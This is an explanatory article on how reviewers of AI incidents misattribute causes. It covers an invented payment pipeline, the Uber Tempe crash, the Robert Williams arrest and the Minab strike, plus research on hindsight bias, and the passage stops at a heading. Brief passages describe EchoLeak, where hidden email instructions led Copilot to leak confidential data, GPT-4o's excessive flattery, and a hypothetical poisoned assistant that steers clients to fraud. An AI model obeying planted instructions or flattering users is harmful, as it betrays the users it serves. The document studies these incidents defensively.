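# Which signal caused the decision? Avoiding hindsight attribution in reviews of AI incidents

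## What does an incident reviewer have to work out?

After a harmful or unwanted event, an AI incident review examines what an AI system did and why. The system is often a pipeline of programs, some of them machine-learning models, that pass data along until one makes a decision, such as whether to release a payment. Before that decision, the pipeline may produce dozens of intermediate outputs, such as a fraud model's score, documents fetched by a search component, or a note written by a language model. Each of these is a candidate signal, which means someone could later name it as the cause of the decision. The trace is the time-ordered record of one run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and decisions.

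A reviewer who opens the trace already knows the outcome. Of the many signals that could have caused the decision, one usually fits the outcome well, but it may have played no part in the decision. Hindsight attribution means naming a cause using knowledge of the outcome, which was not available when the decision was made.

Definitions of an AI incident differ in how much they assume about cause. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead "directly or indirectly" to harm, for example to people, property or critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes alleged harms and near misses, and requires only that an AI system "is implicated". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions.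 Under the OECD definition, nobody can classify an event as an incident without first judging that the system led to the harm, which is part of what the review is meant to establish.

Sidhu and colleagues call the reviewer's task single-incident causal analysis, which means reconstructing what happened in one event and why. The reviewer may have to write down a cause before most of the evidence is in, because official forms call for an early answer. The European Commission's template includes the question "What is the likely cause?" and leaves definitive root causes to a final report. The OECD's framework includes the question of whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

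### A payment that went through

Take an invented payment company whose pipeline decides whether to hold each payment for checking or release it. Two models send scores between 0 and 1 to the program that decides. The list-match score measures how closely a name on the payment resembles a name on a watch list. The behavior score measures how suspicious the payment looks given the customer's past activity. The program applies one rule:

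- Hold the payment if the list-match score is at least 0.80.
- Also hold it if the behavior score is at least 0.90 and the customer is not on a trusted list.
- Otherwise, release it.

The program cannot wait forever, so a score that has not arrived after 200 milliseconds counts as zero.

Commercial systems have similar parts. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, runs a name search that compares spelling and sound. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, an exact match scores 100 and partial matches score lower. Customers of the payments company Stripe write rules as an action followed by a condition. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes a default block on high-risk payments, with a score of 92 as the example, and an allow list that prevents future blocks. Time limits are also common. According to Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, a business that wants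 to approve or decline a card purchase itself has two seconds to respond before its preset timeout settings determine the outcome.

One day the invented pipeline released a payment that turned out to be fraudulent. These were the candidate signals:

| Signal | What the pipeline produced | What the decision had |
|---|---|---|
| List-match score | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Behavior score | 0.91, arriving at 240 milliseconds | 0 |
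| Trusted-list status | Trusted | Trusted |
| Language model's note | A warning of changed bank details | Nothing |

No part of the pipeline read the note. A language model wrote it, the system stored it, and there it stayed.

The company now has to explain the loss, and it could easily say "our model flagged it". This account is flattering because it implies that the fraud detection worked and that the failure lies with whatever or whoever didn't act on the flag. It is also hard to fault from the log. Suppose each component writes its own entries under the payment's reference number. A reviewer who searches for that number finds a behavior score of 0.91, above the rule's threshold of 0.90, and a few lines away a note about changed bank details, as one would expect before a fraud. The score came late and the note went unread, but their entries look the same as the entry for the list-match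 score, which the program did use.

Timestamps may not show that the score was late. The scoring service may date its entry by when it finished computing, so a score finished at 190 milliseconds and delivered at 240 would appear to be on time. The services may also run on different machines, whose clocks may disagree. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that draws on 23 experts, lists delays and inconsistent clocks among the technical problems of reconstructing such systems. Here the score missed the limit by 40 milliseconds, so a scoring service whose clock ran 50 milliseconds behind would record it as on time.

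### Produced, read, changed the outcome

"Our model flagged it" combines three claims about a signal: that the pipeline produced it, that the decision took its value as an input, and that it changed the outcome.

The claims need different evidence. A log entry from the scoring service is enough to show that the service produced a score. To show that the deciding program read the score, the reviewer needs a record from that program's side of which values it read. One such record is a decision pointer, a log entry that names those values as the program decides. No log entry can show by itself that a signal changed the outcome, because that claim compares the run that happened with one that did not. Exactly what to compare depends on what the reviewer means by a cause.

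Computer scientists have drawn much the same distinctions for data in general. In 2013 the web standards body W3C published PROV-DM, a standard vocabulary for provenance, which is the record of where a piece of data came from and what was made from it. The vocabulary has separate terms for generation (an activity finishes producing something), usage (an activity begins to use it) and derivation (one thing comes out of another). By W3C's definition, an activity "could not have been affected by" a thing before it began to use it. Usage does not establish derivation, however. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. W3C concludes that a chain of usage and generation is necessary but not sufficient for derivation. The standard provides a way to record a derivation that somebody has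 established by other means, but no rule for deciding when one exists.

In the payment case, the pipeline produced the 0.91 and the note, but the program that made the decision read neither. They can't have changed the outcome, though their absence might have. The program read a zero in place of the behavior score, and the reviewer still has to examine the effect of that zero, along with the effects of the list-match score and the trusted status. An input that the program read may still have made no difference. With everything else the same, the rule would have released this payment at a list-match score of 0.10, just as it did at 0.62.

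Accident investigators knew long before AI pipelines that a signal can be produced without being read. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, the safety researcher Dekker (2002) discusses an airliner that turned toward the mountains and crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The manufacturer later listed the cockpit indications that would have revealed the turn. The list included a map display "if selected" and a radio beacon that the crew "may have tuned", so it mixed what the instruments could have shown with what was in front of the pilots. Dekker complains more generally that once investigators can show that data was physically available, they assume that the people involved should have noticed it. He distinguishes the availability of data from its observability, which is what a person could have noticed given their tasks and goals at the time.

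When a fixed rule makes the decision, it is clear which inputs the program read. It compared 0.62 with 0.80 and never opened the note. This is harder to determine when a language model makes the decision, because everything in the model's context, the full text available to it for processing, is in one sense an input. If the company had pasted the warning into the prompt of a model that decides on payments, a log of that prompt would show that the warning reached the model, but not that it affected the answer.

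### What investigators need on file

Before testing any of these claims, the reviewer has to reconstruct the run. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes the first step as gathering the data, interpolating what is missing and reconstructing the inputs, outputs and intermediate decisions. Interpolation can introduce a plausible story that the records don't support. For example, a reviewer who has the 0.91 but no record of what the rule received may well assume it received 0.91.

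*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which facts an investigator needs. It covers AI agents, which *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as systems that act directly in the world toward long-term goals with little human intervention. Much of the scheme also applies to simpler pipelines. Ezell and colleagues drew on safety-critical fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the unsafe act, through the conditions and supervision around it, to the organization. They likewise treat an AI incident as the end of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups.

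System factors come from how developers built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that carries data between the model, the user and the tools. These causes can be unclear even to the developer. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI said that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

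Contextual factors are specific to one use of the agent: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it encountered. In an example similar to the late behavior score, a customer-support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When a rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent did with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. The term covers flaws that an investigator can observe in the agent's outputs and behavior, and it does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

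The groups serve to generate hypotheses, and Ezell and colleagues then set out three kinds of information for testing them:

- *Activity logs* hold the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and parsers around the model, together with timestamps and any reasoning text that the model wrote before acting.
- *System documentation and access* covers the exact version of the model and system, settings such as the random seed, and a log of changes. In severe cases it extends to access to the system itself, so that investigators can reconstruct the incident.
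- *Tool information* covers what each tool was and could do, what the agent asked of it and got back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the exchange.

Change logs help only with system factors and tool records only with contextual ones, while a model's reasoning text and actions can bear on all three groups of causes. Since full logs contain private data, Ezell and colleagues propose putting a redacted version in the incident report and having developers keep the rest for investigators who ask. Anthropic's default retention period at the time was 30 days, with up to two years for detected violations of its usage policies. A fraud that a customer notices after six weeks would fall outside the shorter period.

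Ezell and colleagues had no such records when they examined EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers had found, in which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data. From public information, they could name possible causes in all three groups but could not decide between them. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out which, an investigator would need the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defenses.

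For the fraudulent payment, the scheme identifies more factors than "our model flagged it" does. The system factors include the 200-millisecond limit, the conversion of a late score to zero, and the lack of a connection between the note and the rule. The context includes the slow delivery of the score, the customer's trusted status and the changed bank details. The third group is nearly empty because the decision came from a fixed rule that was applied correctly to the available values. The reviewer now has six true statements about the incident but still does not know which of these factors affected the outcome.

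Pustozerova and colleagues, writing about security incidents a year later, add items that bear directly on whether an agent read a signal when making a decision. They want a record of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and they ask investigators to document separately the tools it used and the tools it could have used. The two can differ widely. They point out that Android apps, for example, often request more permissions than they use.

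A reviewer may also lack access to the evidence, or arrive after it is gone. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write that the text assembled for a single call to a model usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it. They describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorized transaction. Plausible causes include poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the assistant's retrieval store, planted instructions, a model update and weak authorization checks. The model's provider, which holds the training data, links the behavior to poisoned examples with high confidence. The firm has only its own logs and components, and can show with medium confidence that the corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behavior. The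 regulator has little beyond the outputs of a model that the provider has since updated, and cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise an investigator in the firm's position to state which parts of the system they could not examine, and to avoid implying a stronger causal claim than the evidence supports.

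## Where has this question come up in real incidents?

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. Within two months, the press had published two quite different explanations of the crash.

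The first came a day after the crash, when Tempe's police chief, citing video from the car's cameras, said that Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" and that the crash would have been difficult to avoid (Jenkins, *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, 2018). The second came from Uber executives, who blamed software too inclined to dismiss objects in the car's path, according to a report by the news site The Information that Meyer relayed in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why* (2018). Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Software Reportedly Decided Not to React Before Fatal Collision* relayed the same report, saying that the sensors had worked and the tuning was at fault.

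The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, then obtained the car's data from Uber. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted where an object would go. The software first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then combined a typical goal for that class, such as following the lane, with the object's past locations, called its tracking history. Whenever the classification changed, the software dropped the history and started again. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as standing still.

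| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, a laser sensor) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
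| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the software starts a plan to slow gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

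Because Uber worried about false alarms, it designed the software to wait one second before braking when avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it couldn't, so the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

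The first two rows of the table show a real case similar to the payment company's late behavior score. The radar detected Herzberg and estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact. At 5.2 seconds, the lidar registered her as a new object with no history or speed. The car's next prediction did not use the radar's estimate, although a reviewer could truthfully write that the car had estimated her speed more than five seconds before hitting her.

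Before the alert sounded, the car slowed from about 45 mph to 40.5 mph for a right turn. That slowdown is also easy to misread as a late reaction to Herzberg.

Uber's early explanation fits part of this sequence. The one-second wait was meant to prevent false alarms, and the software ignored "other" objects unless they were directly in the car's path. But "tuning" suggests that a threshold was set wrongly, and it leaves out the lost history. Without that history, the software kept placing Herzberg at a standstill or in the next lane as she walked across the road. The police chief's explanation is weaker. Herzberg appears on the video only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better there than the recording suggests.

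The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone, which was streaming a television show, as the probable cause, rather than either explanation. It said that Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's limited oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which let her make notes about the software. The tablet's log contained no alerts or notes from the moments before the crash.

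Several changes could have prevented the death, which is one reason there are several explanations for it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its factory emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software drove. Assuming ideal sensors, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognized her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But Uber had made several changes by then, including keeping an object's tracking history and allowing for people who cross mid-block, so the result doesn't show how much any one change helped.

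Even this record has limits. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. The log also records the classifications but not the reasons for them. In one passage the NTSB attributes the failure to recognize a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk, but in another it describes how the software could predict the path of someone outside a crosswalk once it had classified them as a pedestrian.

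### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for the theft, which he had not committed. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* quotes a police report that had reduced the evidence to one sentence: "Facial Recognition came back with a hit".

When the case became public in June 2020, WITF's *The computer got it wrong* (2020) cited charging documents in which police acknowledged that facial recognition had prompted the arrest. Detroit's police chief instead blamed the investigators, and ClickOnDetroit's *'Shoddy investigative work'* (2020) quotes his description of their work in its title.

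Williams's lawsuit produced a much more detailed account. Two of its main sources are *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), which Williams's lawyers commissioned, and the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the sworn testimony of the Michigan State Police examiner who ran the search. The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, helped represent Williams.

Detroit police sent three stills from the store's video. Coulson picked one and cropped it, and two face-matching programs, from the companies Rank One and NEC, compared it with about 49 million photos. Each program returned 243 candidates. A third search, in an FBI system, returned none. Williams was absent from NEC's list and ninth on Rank One's, where his photo came from an expired driver's license. His current license photo was in the same database, but neither program returned it.

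Each of the two programs returned either 243 candidates or none, however weak the resemblance. The "hit" was therefore one of 486 entries, and most of the others had to be wrong whoever the thief was. King quotes the US standards institute NIST as saying that systems set to return a fixed number of results have a false positive rate of 100%, because a search for someone who isn't in the database still returns candidates.

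Coulson turned the entry into an investigative lead by comparing facial features by eye. She testified that she knew NEC's list did not include Williams and did nothing with that information. Four further steps led to the arrest:

- On March 11, 2019, a supervisor approved the lead four minutes after receiving it. Coulson had sent her the lead report but not the candidate lists.
- The state police sent the report to Detroit the same day. Nobody in Detroit's crime intelligence unit compared the photos independently before passing it to the detective. A warning at the top, in bold capitals, stated that it was not probable cause for arrest.
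- On July 30, police showed six photos, including one of Williams, to a representative of the store's security contractor, who picked Williams. This person had never seen the thief, only the same footage.
- On August 25, police requested a warrant. They arrested Williams on January 9, 2020, and four days later the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video.

Neither the approval nor the lineup independently confirmed the match. The supervisor checked Coulson's choice without seeing the alternatives, and the witness was looking at the same poor footage that had started the search.

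These documents show how a candidate became a suspect, but they can't fully explain Coulson's choice. She wrote up only the comparisons that produced leads, so she recorded why she chose Williams but not why she rejected the eight photos above his on Rank One's list. She could not recall how many photos she had compared, though she typically went through about 150 for a poor image.

Her later explanation is also hard to reconcile with her notes. In 2019 she rated the store image "poor" and listed the ears among the features that were obstructed or not visible. In 2023 she testified that she had liked how the position of the tips of Williams's ears compared with that image. Both could be true if only the tips showed. Still, a reviewer should give more weight to the notes, because she made them before anyone knew the match was wrong.

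King also proposes image quality and skin tone as causes. He estimates that the thief's eyes were only 17 to 20 pixels apart in the image, while vendors had told him that the risk of a false match rises significantly below 35. He also cites a NIST study in which false positive rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100 between demographic groups. Williams is Black, and King's own research found more false positives for African Americans. Both factors make a false match more likely in general, but the findings can't show that either one put Williams ninth in this search.

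"The computer got it wrong" and "shoddy investigative work" can both be true. The search supplied the name, and police then treated it as stronger evidence than the warning in the report allowed. An account that names only the computer or only the detectives leaves out either the people who could have stopped the arrest or the choice the state police had already made.

### The strike on a school in Minab

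On February 28, 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) puts the death toll at about 120 children and reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled military system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

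According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials give three explanations: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026).

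All three accounts could be partly right, since an old database entry could pass through software to an officer who approves the target despite a warning. But each account needs different evidence. To test the first, an investigator would need the date of the information in the target's file. Testing the second requires knowing who received a warning and whether it reached them before the approval. Testing the third requires knowing what Maven displayed, what the person who approved the strike read, and what else that person checked.

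Palantir's denial and Amodei's remarks leave those questions open. The lack of evidence against the software may mean that it worked, or that nobody outside the inquiry has seen the logs. Even if a human makes the final decision, it is still unclear which outputs that person relied on.

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

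Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) reports, citing officials involved in the investigation, that US officials knew within hours that their military was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so its account needs to be confirmed by the findings themselves. If there was a "cascade" of failures, reviewers would be wrong to look for one faulty signal.

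### Who held the record

In Tempe, the car recorded its classifications as it drove, and Uber, the company with the most to lose, held the data. The NTSB checked Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against Volvo's own recorders, and the two matched. Volvo's recorders did not capture how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the NTSB depended on Uber for that central part of the sequence. The NTSB had little reason to favor one culprit, because it does not assign fault or liability and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

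The Detroit records were split between the state police, who had run the search, and the Detroit police, who had built the case and had received the lead report without the candidate lists. A lawsuit brought the records together, but by the time Coulson testified, almost four years after the search, she had forgotten details that nobody had written down. King was working for Williams's side, which had an interest in the answer, but Coulson, a state police employee, gave the same ranks under oath.

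In the Minab case, the Pentagon is investigating a strike by its own forces and controls what the public learns about the result. Palantir and Anthropic have products to defend, and the officials who speak to reporters may have colleagues or careers to protect. Until the findings come out, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone recorded what the person who approved the strike had read.

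## Why do reviewers settle on the wrong signal?

Some of the early explanations of the Uber crash and the Williams arrest came from people with a reputation to protect, but a reviewer with nothing at stake can also pick the wrong signal. Psychologists have studied several tendencies that can cause this mistake. Knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important and how good the decision looks. People also tend to name unusual factors as causes and to favor explanations that suit them.

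### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints three experiments on it that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. In the first, students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some learned only that four outcomes were possible. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of the four as the true outcome, though for most of these students it was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

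In one group of students, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, those who had read an outcome judged it more likely than those who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. These ratings apply most directly to incident reviews, because reviewers also have to judge how relevant each candidate signal was. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Its average rating was 4.28 among students who knew no outcome, 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory, and 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurka victory.

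Trying to set the outcome aside made little difference. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know it. In the third, 94 students guessed how others who did not know the outcome would answer, and the gap was 8.7 points. Students who knew an outcome also gave more reasons for their answers, so a well-argued review may still be biased.

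Fischhoff suggests that people fit the outcome into what they already know until the whole makes sense, without noticing the adjustment. They may also reason backward from the outcome, which hides the other ways events could have gone, much as solving a maze from the exit hides the wrong turns.

A payment reviewer who knows about the fraud sees the behavior score and the unread note as the important entries, and the list-match score as background. If the payment had been genuine, the same note might have seemed irrelevant, since honest customers change banks too. The reviewer may also believe that anyone reading the log that day would have noticed the warning.

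Later research supports a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and people's judgments, equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. It also found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, which are more like incident reviews.

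Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 people, finding a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), may not be independent of this one, since both studies looked at depressive symptoms and report the main result in almost the same words.

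Telling reviewers about the bias is unlikely to help. Guilbault and colleagues did not find smaller effects in studies that tried to reduce the bias, and Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result even when you know exactly how risky it was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) separated it from hindsight bias by telling participants the odds, so they did not have to estimate them.

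In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

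The physician might have known something the students did not, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment using gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one gamble, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. This is much larger than the typical hindsight effect, but it comes from a single scenario. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so not all of them were violating their own standards. Only 44 thought it should not, and even they rated the decision 0.75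 points higher after a success.

Judging a decision harshly may affect where a reviewer looks, though it does not by itself lead the reviewer to a wrong signal. Baron and Hershey expected a bad outcome to make the arguments against a decision seem more important. In their second experiment, with 41 students, this happened when a physician chose surgery, but not when a patient did or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. Attention to those arguments can therefore explain only part of why people judge decisions more harshly after a bad outcome.

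The payment company's 200-millisecond limit traded some safety for speed, and whether that was a good trade depends on how often a fraud is missed because its score arrives late. The limit looks reckless after this loss, though it would have seemed sensible after a year without one. A reviewer who has decided that the release was a bad decision may then look for something the program ignored, and find the unread note.

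### The unusual factor

Even a reviewer who has reconstructed the run correctly has to choose what to call the cause. An outcome usually depends on many factors, and people rarely name them all. Psychologists call this choice causal selection. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) describes how people more often select a factor that violates a norm than one that conforms to it.

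In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested a story about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and faculty members are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. People tend to name the professor as the cause, although the receptionist would also have had a pen if the assistant had not taken one.

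Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that norms affect which of those alternatives seem relevant. By "norm" they mean both what usually happens and what ought to happen. It is more natural to imagine the professor following the rule than the assistant giving up a pen that the rule allows. Henne and colleagues found that norms also affect judgments about outcomes that have not happened yet, so the preference does not require hindsight.

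Naming the unusual factor is often useful because it may be the easiest thing to prevent next time, but it is a mistake when that factor made no difference. In the payment case, getting the score 40 milliseconds earlier would not by itself have stopped the fraud, because the rule releases a trusted customer's payment even at a behavior score of 0.91. Reviewers can still easily blame the late score because it stands out. The customer's trusted status is easier to overlook because it worked as the company intended.

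### Self-interest

An explanation may also appeal to people because it protects them. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a review of bias in the legal system, describes research in which forensic experts tended to support the side that had hired them, even when the evidence was identical. Dror also suggests that forensic pathologists may avoid classifying a death in police custody as a homicide, because calling it "natural" or "undetermined" often means there is no full investigation.

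Some of this is deliberate. Dror cites an analysis of firearms examiners who intentionally withheld findings that would have excluded a suspect's gun. But he considers unconscious bias more common and harder to detect, and he rejects the idea that it affects only dishonest or incompetent people.

Dror's evidence comes from criminal cases, and the effect may be stronger or weaker in a company that reviews its own software, but the incentives are easy to see. "Our model flagged it" suits the team that built the fraud model, and the team in charge of the trusted list would be happy to blame a slow network. A cause that is easy to fix is also appealing. The company could raise the time limit to 300 milliseconds in an afternoon and close the case, whereas changing who gets trusted status might annoy its best customers.

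An outside reviewer would have less reason to prefer one of these answers, but could still have hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's analysis suggested that the bias's main causes are cognitive rather than motivational.

### Choosing a face from a list

In 2025 two groups of psychologists tested how suggestive extra information affects judgments about faces when people assess a system's output or a possible match. Neither group told participants how a case had ended, so these studies did not test hindsight.

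In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) recruited 156 US adults online and excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose. Of the remaining 149, all but one completed two tasks, and that person completed only the second. In each task, participants compared a criminal suspect's face from a surveillance camera with three candidates that a facial recognition program had supposedly returned. The researchers had actually found the candidates through an image search, and all three were presumably innocent.

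In one task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned each candidate a similarity score of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each candidate a piece of background: convictions for similar crimes, military service, or imprisonment at the time of the crime. Participants rated each candidate's resemblance to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked one candidate or none.

| Information shown with the face | Average resemblance | Share of all picks |
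|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked but not whom participants picked. They explained about 10% of the variation in the ratings after allowing for differences between participants (partial eta squared = 0.10) but had almost no effect on the picks (V = 0.03). The background information did affect the picks, and the man with similar past crimes received about half of them (V = 0.38). The information's overall effect on the ratings was small and narrowly missed statistical significance (partial eta squared = 0.02, p = 0.058).

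In the score task, 74% of participants picked an innocent person, as did 57% in the background task. These figures do not measure bias, because some people would have picked someone even without the added information, and no group saw the faces without it.

The participants were also untrained, and many paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude people who did worse, but kept them because there were so many. Inattention may explain why one candidate's prison record did not protect him, even though it should have ruled him out. Some participants may have noticed that he had been in prison, but not that he was there at the time of the crime.

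*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) did include a condition without added information. In the study, 195 people watched 36 short videos of someone walking down a corridor. After each video, they read that a "super-recognizer", a person with exceptional face recognition, had judged the next photo a match or not a match, or that no super-recognizer had seen it. They then saw the photo and decided for themselves. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of six.

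| Supposed expert's verdict | Photo of the same person | Photo of someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 5.01 | 4.53 |
| None | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| Not a match | 4.53 | 5.00 |

A wrong verdict clearly reduced accuracy when the photo showed the same person. When it showed someone else, a correct verdict improved accuracy, but the drop from 4.72 to 4.53 with a wrong verdict was not statistically significant. People with better face memory were no less affected, but only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recognizer, so this is weak evidence about super-recognizers.

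Here another person's verdict changed decisions, but in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment a numerical score did not. A reviewer may therefore be swayed more by a colleague's theory or a suggestive customer history than by the 0.91. But the evidence for this is weak. Stewart and Kukucka used only white faces with the scores and only Black faces with the background information, and most of their participants were white. People find it harder to recognize faces of another race, which could also explain the difference.

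In the Williams case, the supervisor and the Detroit police likewise knew the examiner's verdict before they could form their own.

### When the outcome is evidence

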